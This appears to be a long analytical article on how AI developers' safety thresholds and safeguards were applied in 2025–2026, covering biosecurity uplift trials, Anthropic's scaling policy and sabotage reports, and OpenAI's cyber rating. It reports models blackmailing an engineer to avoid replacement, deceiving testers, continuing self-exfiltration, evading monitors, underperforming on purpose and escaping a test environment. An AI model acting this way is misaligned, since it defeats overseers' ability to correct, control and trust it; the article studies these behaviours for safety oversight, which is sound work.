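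Expert opinion had also been shifting. As late as December 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere had reviewed the literature and found no immediate risk from current models, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. Anthropic contrasts a 2023 experiment, in which language models made no significant difference to written attack plans, with its own trial, in which they made a large difference. Those results answer the claim that models merely repeat what a search engine would find, but not Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection to treating a good plan as a sign that someone could carry it out. A laboratory trial of novices reported in early 2026 gave that objection some support.

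Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more concerned about people with training, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about the novices covered by the companies' thresholds. A trained person already has the practical skills that sceptics say a model cannot teach, and would be better placed to notice the model's mistakes.

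## Why no misalignment trigger fired in 2025

All the safeguards that the three companies activated as a precaution in 2025 protect against misuse. Over the same months, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tested whether their models might deceive or resist the people in charge of them. Some of Anthropic's results were alarming, but the company did not respond by activating any of the stronger safeguards in its policy.

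### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4

In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that its values were different. Earlier models also tried blackmail, but less often.

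Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and had instructed it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Because the scenario was built to elicit blackmail, the 84% rate doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

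Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of the model. Apollo reported that this version deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally.

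Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour and called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning". It attributed Apollo's findings largely to a fault in the early version, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such instructions. After they restored it and made several other changes to the training, the model very rarely complied.

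Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, it judged that the model's behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models. There were good reasons to discount Apollo's original results, because most of the tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" and none gave it the ordinary instructions of a helpful assistant. But rerunning them would have been the obvious way to check that the problem was fixed, and without that, the only evidence came from Anthropic.

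The released version of Claude Opus 4 also tended to continue copying itself out of Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already started. Anthropic added training against this only very late. It relied instead on its security, which it considered sufficient to stop a model this capable, and on its finding that models generally avoid starting such attempts.

Anthropic found concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" but no major new risk. It saw no coherent hidden goals, and it thought the model generally preferred to behave safely and was bad at pursuing harmful aims on its own.

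Anthropic's published reasoning for ASL-3 included none of this and concerned only CBRN weapons. The company reported the alignment assessment separately from the tests that its policy required. It responded to the early version's behaviour with substantial retraining, which it did voluntarily and could judge by its own standards. The policy required a formal case about misalignment only if a model reached one of the AI research thresholds, and Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4 had not.

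### What Google DeepMind found in Deep Think

Google DeepMind had two thresholds for this kind of danger, called Instrumental Reasoning levels, and it tested Deep Think's situational awareness and stealth against them. In one stealth challenge, a model plays a customer support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules, as long as an overseer does not catch it.

Deep Think solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. It matched human performance on one of the stealth challenges and came close on another, but made little progress on the other two. Google DeepMind did not count a fifth stealth challenge because earlier models had already solved it, and assumed that Deep Think could too. Google DeepMind marked both Instrumental Reasoning levels as not reached.

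Outside testing for deceptive alignment was still under way when Deep Think launched, but Google DeepMind wrote that its internal results gave it confidence. In the same document, it said it needed more evaluation to decide where the model stood on biological weapons. These judgements are consistent because Deep Think had done well on the biology tests and badly on the deceptive alignment tests. However, outsiders cannot tell how far the model was from Level 1, because the model card doesn't give the score at which the company would have treated that level as reached.

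### Thresholds that measured ability

The immediate reasons no misalignment trigger fired are on record. Claude Opus 4 was below Anthropic's AI research threshold, Deep Think was below Google DeepMind's Instrumental Reasoning levels, and OpenAI rated no model High in cybersecurity in 2025. It is harder to establish why the companies wrote policies under which bad behaviour alone could not set off a required safeguard.

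No misalignment trigger fired in 2025 partly because developers' policies set few thresholds for misalignment. More importantly, the thresholds that did exist all measured what a model could do. A model could attempt blackmail in every test and still not be good enough at research or hacking to reach any of them, and Claude Opus 4 came close to fitting this description.

Until April 2025, one of the tracked categories in OpenAI's framework was "Model Autonomy". The new version kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category with thresholds, but moved long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate independently to research categories, which have no thresholds. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards were also research categories. OpenAI defined these two in terms of "ability and propensity", so the framework did cover what a model tends to do. But OpenAI listed only potential responses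 for research categories, such as requiring that safeguards for a model rated High in a tracked category still work if the model tries to undermine them.

Google DeepMind had a suitable threshold and tested the model against it, but the model scored low, so a shortage of thresholds doesn't explain its case. OpenAI had tied its protections against misalignment to the High threshold in cybersecurity, so when it demanded more evidence there than in biology, it also delayed these protections. Nothing in its published reasoning suggests that it intended the delay.

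### What a test of behaviour can prove

If a model scores badly on a fair test of laboratory knowledge, it can give an attacker only limited help. A clean result on a test of behaviour is less reassuring, because the model may misbehave only in untested situations or behave better when it recognises the test. Anthropic acknowledged that hidden goals are by definition difficult to test for, and said that a major risk in such assessments is that the model recognises a scenario as fictional. It found possible signs of recognition in 5 of 414 transcripts from its audits of Claude Opus 4. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 18.

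A short calculation shows how little a clean record can establish. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no bad behaviour. The highest rate of bad behaviour, p, that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

If a model shows no misbehavior in 414 trials, the upper limit on its misbehavior rate is about 0.7%, so it could still misbehave about 7,000 times in a million conversations. This limit holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and running more trials of the same kind cannot confirm that.

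Anthropic's statements support this explanation, but it accounts for only part of what happened, because tests of Claude Opus 4 did find bad behaviour that was hard to interpret. Testers usually need an extreme scenario to observe rare behaviour, so the developer can reasonably attribute what they find to the scenario. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a critic can reasonably suspect that the model recognised the test. Biology tests are imperfect measures of real-world risk too, but Anthropic had a rule for them that resolved doubtful results in favour of more safeguards.

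A developer can avoid some of this by testing whether a model could deceive its overseers, regardless of its inclinations, as Google DeepMind's challenges do. Anthropic was also reassured that when testers told Claude Opus 4 to do something harmful while carrying out an innocent request, the model consistently failed to hide this from a monitor. A low score on such tests is reassuring, as it is in biology, but only until models become good at hiding things.

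A model might also fail such tests on purpose. Anthropic looked for signs of this in transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and found no strategic underperformance. On one biology test, however, the version without safety training planned to leave out detail in around 2% of transcripts because it thought the material was harmful. Anthropic considered its AI research tests less vulnerable, partly because they draw on how its staff use the model every day.

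### Safeguards, experts and pathways to harm

By May 2025, Anthropic had filters for biological weapons ready to switch on, but no developer had safeguards against misalignment that were as well developed. Anthropic called its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 a pilot, and had not yet used most of the methods it expected to eventually rely on for inspecting a model's internal workings. As late as February 2026, OpenAI was checking its staff's use of its coding models only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

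The gap in readiness is therefore well documented, but the claim that it kept companies from setting stricter triggers is an inference. It seems likely, because the low cost of the biological safeguards did much to help companies adopt them early. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because some useful measures already existed. Google DeepMind had chosen automated monitoring as the remedy for its first Instrumental Reasoning level, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were running some form of internal monitoring before the end of 2025. Either company could have formally required monitoring for a model that behaved as the early version of Claude Opus 4 did.

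Misuse is also easier to describe than misalignment. Someone building a weapon has to complete a series of steps, and specialists know where people usually fail. Of the explanations, this one has the clearest support in a developer's policy. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm and tests whose results closely reflect the potential for that harm. It made long-range autonomy and self-replication subjects for research, rather than tracking them closely, because their threat models were immature.

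Anthropic had a procedure for using experts' concerns about biology to set a safety level, but apparently none for using Apollo's advice that way. A lack of outside experts is a less convincing explanation, since Apollo was an outside expert and its advice not to deploy the early version was blunter than anything Anthropic published from its biology testers.

### A trigger that would never switch off

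If Anthropic had modelled a misalignment rule on its biological one, the rule would have required stronger safeguards for any model in which the company could not rule out dangerous goals. Nobody knows how to prove that a capable model has no such goals, so the rule would have applied to every new release. A company might well consider such a trigger useless because it would not distinguish one model from another. This is an inference, and the companies' 2025 policies do not give this reason.

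A misalignment trigger based on what a developer "cannot rule out" risks staying on permanently, but this is avoidable. Google DeepMind's lower Instrumental Reasoning level contains those words, but the company could place Deep Think below it because the definition first requires a model to have enough awareness and stealth to undermine human control. More capable models will presumably meet that requirement one day, and the trigger would then stay on.

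A permanent trigger may also be sensible. OpenAI soon treated every new model in the GPT-5 family as High in biology, so the rating no longer distinguished between them but still kept the filters running. If a danger applies to all capable models, a standing requirement is simpler than a threshold. In November 2025, Anthropic adopted something close to a standing requirement for misalignment, after a trial run on Claude Opus 4.

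### The pilot report on sabotage

That trial run was a pilot sabotage risk report, which Anthropic finalised on 26 October 2025. Anthropic (2025) uses "sabotage" to mean autonomous misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding cases where people intend the harm. The report was practice for the argument that the company expected to have to make once a model reached its AI R&D-4 threshold. Because Claude Opus 4 was below that threshold, Anthropic described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy.

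The argument rests on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It is unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may still do clearly misaligned things in rare, isolated cases.

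Anthropic then examined nine ways a model might cause serious trouble, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, planting flaws in code or tampering with the training data of later models. It was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm its developer, but considered this the furthest removed from a catastrophe. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The report gives no probability because its contributors did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one.

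Anthropic acknowledged that it was not highly confident its sabotage tests had shown the full extent of the model's abilities. It also disclosed that its training had probably discouraged Claude Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. The company had moved away from this practice in newer models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report, including the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic published both reviews with the report. This was more outside scrutiny than the policy then required for a model below the threshold.

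The report was still a much weaker precaution than ASL-3. It came five months after the model's release, and Anthropic revised it to describe the existing situation more clearly, without adding safeguards. It covers Claude Opus 4.1 but not the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which had shown warning signs of recognising when they were being tested. Anthropic expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments.

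### The AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic had planned to rule out AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, if a model scored below certain levels. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached those levels, so Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who used the model intensively. None thought it could fully do an entry-level researcher's job. The company expected it to lack the judgement and coherence for weeks of independent work.

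Anthropic did not write a full case about misalignment for Claude Opus 4.5. It had found less misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.5 than in any other recent frontier model, and strongly believed it could make at least as good a case as it had for Claude Opus 4. It also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it could comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". Since new flagship models are nearly always more capable, this meant writing a report for nearly every one.

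The difficult decision came with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated most of the automated tests by February 2026. In one test, which asks a model to make code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. This exceeded Anthropic's threshold of 300-fold, which the company equated with 40 hours of expert work, and was more than twice the speed-up the model achieved with the standard tools. Better tools might therefore bring out abilities that the other tests had missed.

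With the tests exhausted, Anthropic based its decision mainly on another staff survey. It asked 16 employees whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement, so its conclusion must depend on more than these counts. The employees estimated that the model raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

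In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the outside commentator thezvi responded "Yikes" to this reliance on a survey of employees. He agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but thought its process for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's was worse. The survey is weak evidence because the sample is small, the respondents work for the developer, and they had to forecast the effect of tools that did not yet exist. However, they did know the work that the threshold describes, which no benchmark had captured.

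Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but placed it in a "gray zone" where the margin was unclear. The company compared this caution to its handling of Claude Opus 4 and CBRN weapons, and prepared a sabotage risk report of the kind the threshold requires. This was the closest any of the companies had come to a precautionary activation for misalignment. Anthropic's policy probably also required this response, because a company that calls the margin unclear can hardly show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

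The step took much less work than ASL-3 had, because Anthropic already had the required security in place and only had to write the case about misalignment. It published the case on 10 February, after the launch, so outsiders could not examine it beforehand. Anthropic again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed this case too, using nonpublic information from Anthropic and its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could handle.

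Some of the support for the earlier argument had weakened. Claude Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at carrying out suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors. Staff short of time had also used the model to fix the software that tested it. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, because it had found no sign of coherent dangerous goals, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the results.

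### OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the same justification OpenAI had used in biology, that there was no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold but the company could not rule it out. The model was also the first to pass the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its main cybersecurity tests. Some results from those tests and from outside testers follow.

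| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on web applications (OpenAI's test of consistency) | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Apollo: sabotage of AI research (maximum 1.00) | 0.66 | 0.88 |

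OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December because the model was not consistent enough. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded about three more times in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. Its improvement on simulated networks was clearer, but it failed every challenge in a harder set from Irregular that requires planning an attack in several stages. OpenAI still did not regard good results on its own tests as proof of High capability, but it now decided that passing all three tests was enough to require the safeguards.

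The new safeguards mainly address misuse. They include refusal training, a two-stage monitor like the one for biology, account penalties, and identity checks for people who often do high-risk security work. Testers found six universal jailbreaks against the monitor. OpenAI planned to fix them but did not consider them a reason to delay the launch.

High in cybersecurity was the one rating in OpenAI's framework that required safeguards against misalignment, because a model good at hacking might get past the company's own controls. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that these safeguards appeared to be missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued this broke the law as well as a promise. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 had required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow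 it, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous, and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group confirmed this judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

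The text mostly supports the critics' reading. OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, but the entry that lists the required safeguards sets no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments a company can use to show that its protections against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make that argument in a safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report.

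OpenAI also applied opposite burdens of proof in the same launch. It activated the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but held back the misalignment safeguards because the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for such autonomy and was relying on substitutes. But its system card also reports that OpenAI thought the results on simulated networks suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy", and that a US government testing centre found the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Government experts were using the model in that work, so the finding doesn't show that the model could have done the same without direction, but it does make it hard to rule out long-range autonomy with confidence.

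OpenAI had more reassuring evidence about the model's behaviour. Its internal monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo found little covert deception, though the model sometimes deliberately underperformed in tests and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo's sabotage score shows only that the model could carry out the technical steps when told to, in a simple setting where it did not have to escape detection. But Apollo warned that improvements of this size may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do harm.

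The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute returned in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident involved later models, so it does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it shows how quickly an argument based on what a company's models cannot yet do can stop applying.

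## New trials and a rewritten policy in early 2026

When the three companies added their biological safeguards in 2025, nobody had run a large trial of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported one in February 2026, and found that access to models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work. In a trial that another team published the same month, novices solved biology problems at a computer, and those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without.

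Six days after the date on the laboratory paper, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had applied ASL-3.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 also had current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

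The five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

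| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

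The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines evidence from all five tasks. Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished.

The main result depends on nine successes. Its interval includes the possibility of models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

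The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and finished the cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them more of the people with models succeeded. The advantage in cell culture had a p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended regularly. Both p-values are one-sided, which makes them smaller than the usual two-sided ones. The people who kept attending are also no longer a purely random sample.

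Some of the difficulty came from the models' mistakes. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants with models had a lower opinion of the models by the eighth week than in the second.

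This complicates the sceptics' argument that hands-on skill is the main barrier. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, although the skill is supposed to require a mentor. Assembling DNA was much harder, and part of what participants lacked was correct information, which a better model could supply.

### The trial at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

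Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Average accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, a ratio closer to 3.4, so the 4.16 figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. Expert scores were available for four of the question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

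People did not score higher with models on a long virology benchmark, averaging 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper behind the task, so the models had less to contribute. The models did not receive the paper. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a model would help someone who had to find the right paper first.

Anthropic used similar long virology tasks to test for ASL-3 capability, and Claude Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one of them. If novices with the right paper do as well without a model, a high score by a model working alone is weak evidence of how much it would add to what a person can already do.

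The trial's main weakness is that only ten people answered the written questions, although each answered many. Participants also knew whether they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### Why the results differ

The two trials used many of the same models, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. Participants at a computer needed to reach a correct answer. Those in the laboratory also had to recognise unhealthy cells, keep samples free of contamination and carry out procedures over several days, and one mistake could ruin the rest of the work.

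The ratios also start from different baselines. In cell culture, access to models raised the success rate from 55.3% to 68.8%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points and a ratio of 1.25. On the questions answered at a computer, accuracy rose by about 12 points from a base of 5%, a ratio of more than 3. The gains in points are nearly equal, but the second ratio is much larger because hardly anyone could answer the questions without help.

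Laboratory tasks also depend on each other. In an invented case, 55% of people succeed at one step, 30% at the next and 40% at the last. If success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another, the share who finish is

0.55 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.066

or 6.6%. If a model raises the first figure to 69% and leaves the others alone, 8.3% finish. In a group of 77 that means about one extra person, which a trial of this size could not detect. A model can be a great help with knowledge and still barely change how many people finish, if the hardest step needs something else.

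### What the trials can say about the 2025 decisions

The laboratory trial comes closer to answering the question the companies faced. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start, GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them, whereas OpenAI had tested novices on ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. But participants switched freely between models, so nobody can attribute the result to any single model, including Claude Opus 4.

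Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to a threshold of 2.8 times, which suits laboratory success rates better than scores for written plans. The interval that Hong and colleagues published for the main outcome ends at 2.62, just below the threshold, so a reader might conclude that mid-2025 models were safely under it.

The margin is too thin for that. A common approximation for the uncertainty of such a ratio is

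standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.651

which puts the upper limit at 0.79 × e^(1.96 × 0.651), or 2.83. By this method the interval includes 2.8, and by the researchers' method it doesn't. If one more person with a model had succeeded, the approximation would give an upper limit of about 3.3.

This null result is too imprecise to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. The interval ends too close to the threshold to show that a model was sufficiently far below it, as Anthropic's 2025 rule required, but a best estimate of 0.79 can't show that a model was dangerous either. The thresholds don't specify a number, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold increase counts as significant help.

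The trial does make very large effects less likely. Anthropic's upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, is well outside the interval, at least for novices doing this work over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But they also barred participants from studying between sessions, and a determined attacker would have more time.

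The results of the computer-based trial are harder to apply to Claude Opus 4, because only 11% of participants used that model. Most of the help came from models such as o3, which the companies had released without the higher safeguards. The large gains could mean that those safeguards came late, or only that written tests no longer indicated whether a model had reached the threshold. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. They do support adding filters to refusal training, because nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

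The companies could hardly have waited for this evidence. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and published six months later. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

### Anthropic's later results

Anthropic ran further trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected partners in April 2026. In one trial, participants wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. According to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, they averaged 11.6 critical failures with only the internet, 6.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with the new model. In another trial, people with biology doctorates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. No participant in that trial, and no model working alone, produced a plan without critical shortcomings. However, experts consistently produced plans that were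 largely feasible.

As in May 2025, the written work improved but still contained important errors. Neither trial tested the laboratory work in which Hong and colleagues had found little difference.

Anthropic still thought it "hard to be confident" whether a model passed the basic biological threshold, and applied the classifiers anyway. It said it may analyse a threshold in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards, because the answer then matters less to its risk assessment. In effect, the company had turned its approach to Claude Opus 4 into a general practice.

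By June, Anthropic no longer presented the basic threshold as an open question. *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of that month's system card, records that Anthropic treats the model as having the basic capability. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

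An outside assessment of the next version, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. The reviewers were less satisfied with the evidence, because Anthropic had relied heavily on the opinions of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions about these weapons. As models improved, the uncertainty had therefore moved to a higher threshold, where the tests take longer and fewer people are qualified to judge the results.

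### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic assessed the 2025 cases when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, writing that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them, so it had applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, probably the one by Hong and colleagues, but considered its results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available before such a study could finish.

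Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would not only trigger its own safeguards but also give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it wrote that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case for taking multilateral action". This is a drawback of acting early, because a company that protects its model without waiting for proof may never obtain the proof that others would want to see.

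Anthropic was partly responsible for this problem, since it never published a final answer on Claude Opus 4. Its complaint also applies better to governments than to competitors, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon added similar safeguards. Anthropic counts the spread of such classifiers among the policy's successes. Companies adopted these fairly cheap measures on weak evidence. It is doubtful that stronger evidence would have moved governments, because Anthropic also blames a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth.

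### What happened to the commitment to pause

The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Later versions retained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, most of which depend on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

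| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
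| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong protections | None to delay |
| The model is not yet highly capable | None to delay |

The last two rows follow from what the policy leaves out. People who worry about a race usually have in mind a close one with at least one careless competitor, and version 3.0 contains no promise to stop in that situation.

Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as RAND's top level of security against theft by states, which RAND considers impossible at present. Anthropic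 could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Because the old policy already had an exception for less careful competitors, the main change is to the default. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could point to such a rival, whereas it may now continue unless one of the narrow conditions for a delay applies. Version 3.0 also has no equivalent of the old rule for doubtful cases. That rule had been easy to follow with ASL-3, but at a higher level, where Anthropic did not know how to build the safeguards, the same uncertainty could have forced it to stop.

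Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its 2025 biological safeguards, the ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, it plans protections of about the same strength that cover a wider range of uses. It recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, which would probably include much stronger security.

The new policy also has a misalignment threshold for models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive systems and that are capable enough for serious sabotage to be "plausible". The 2025 thresholds depended only on ability, but this one also depends on how people use a model. Anthropic determined that Claude Mythos Preview met it, as some earlier models had, and judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than before. Unlike ASL-3, this threshold does not automatically bring new safeguards, because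 Anthropic mainly promises to report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring.

Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements with a risk report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. Such goals can still produce results. One goal listed in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic, which both sets the goals and assesses its own progress, judged in October 2026 that it had met this one nearly three months early.

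Four revisions followed by July, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
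| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
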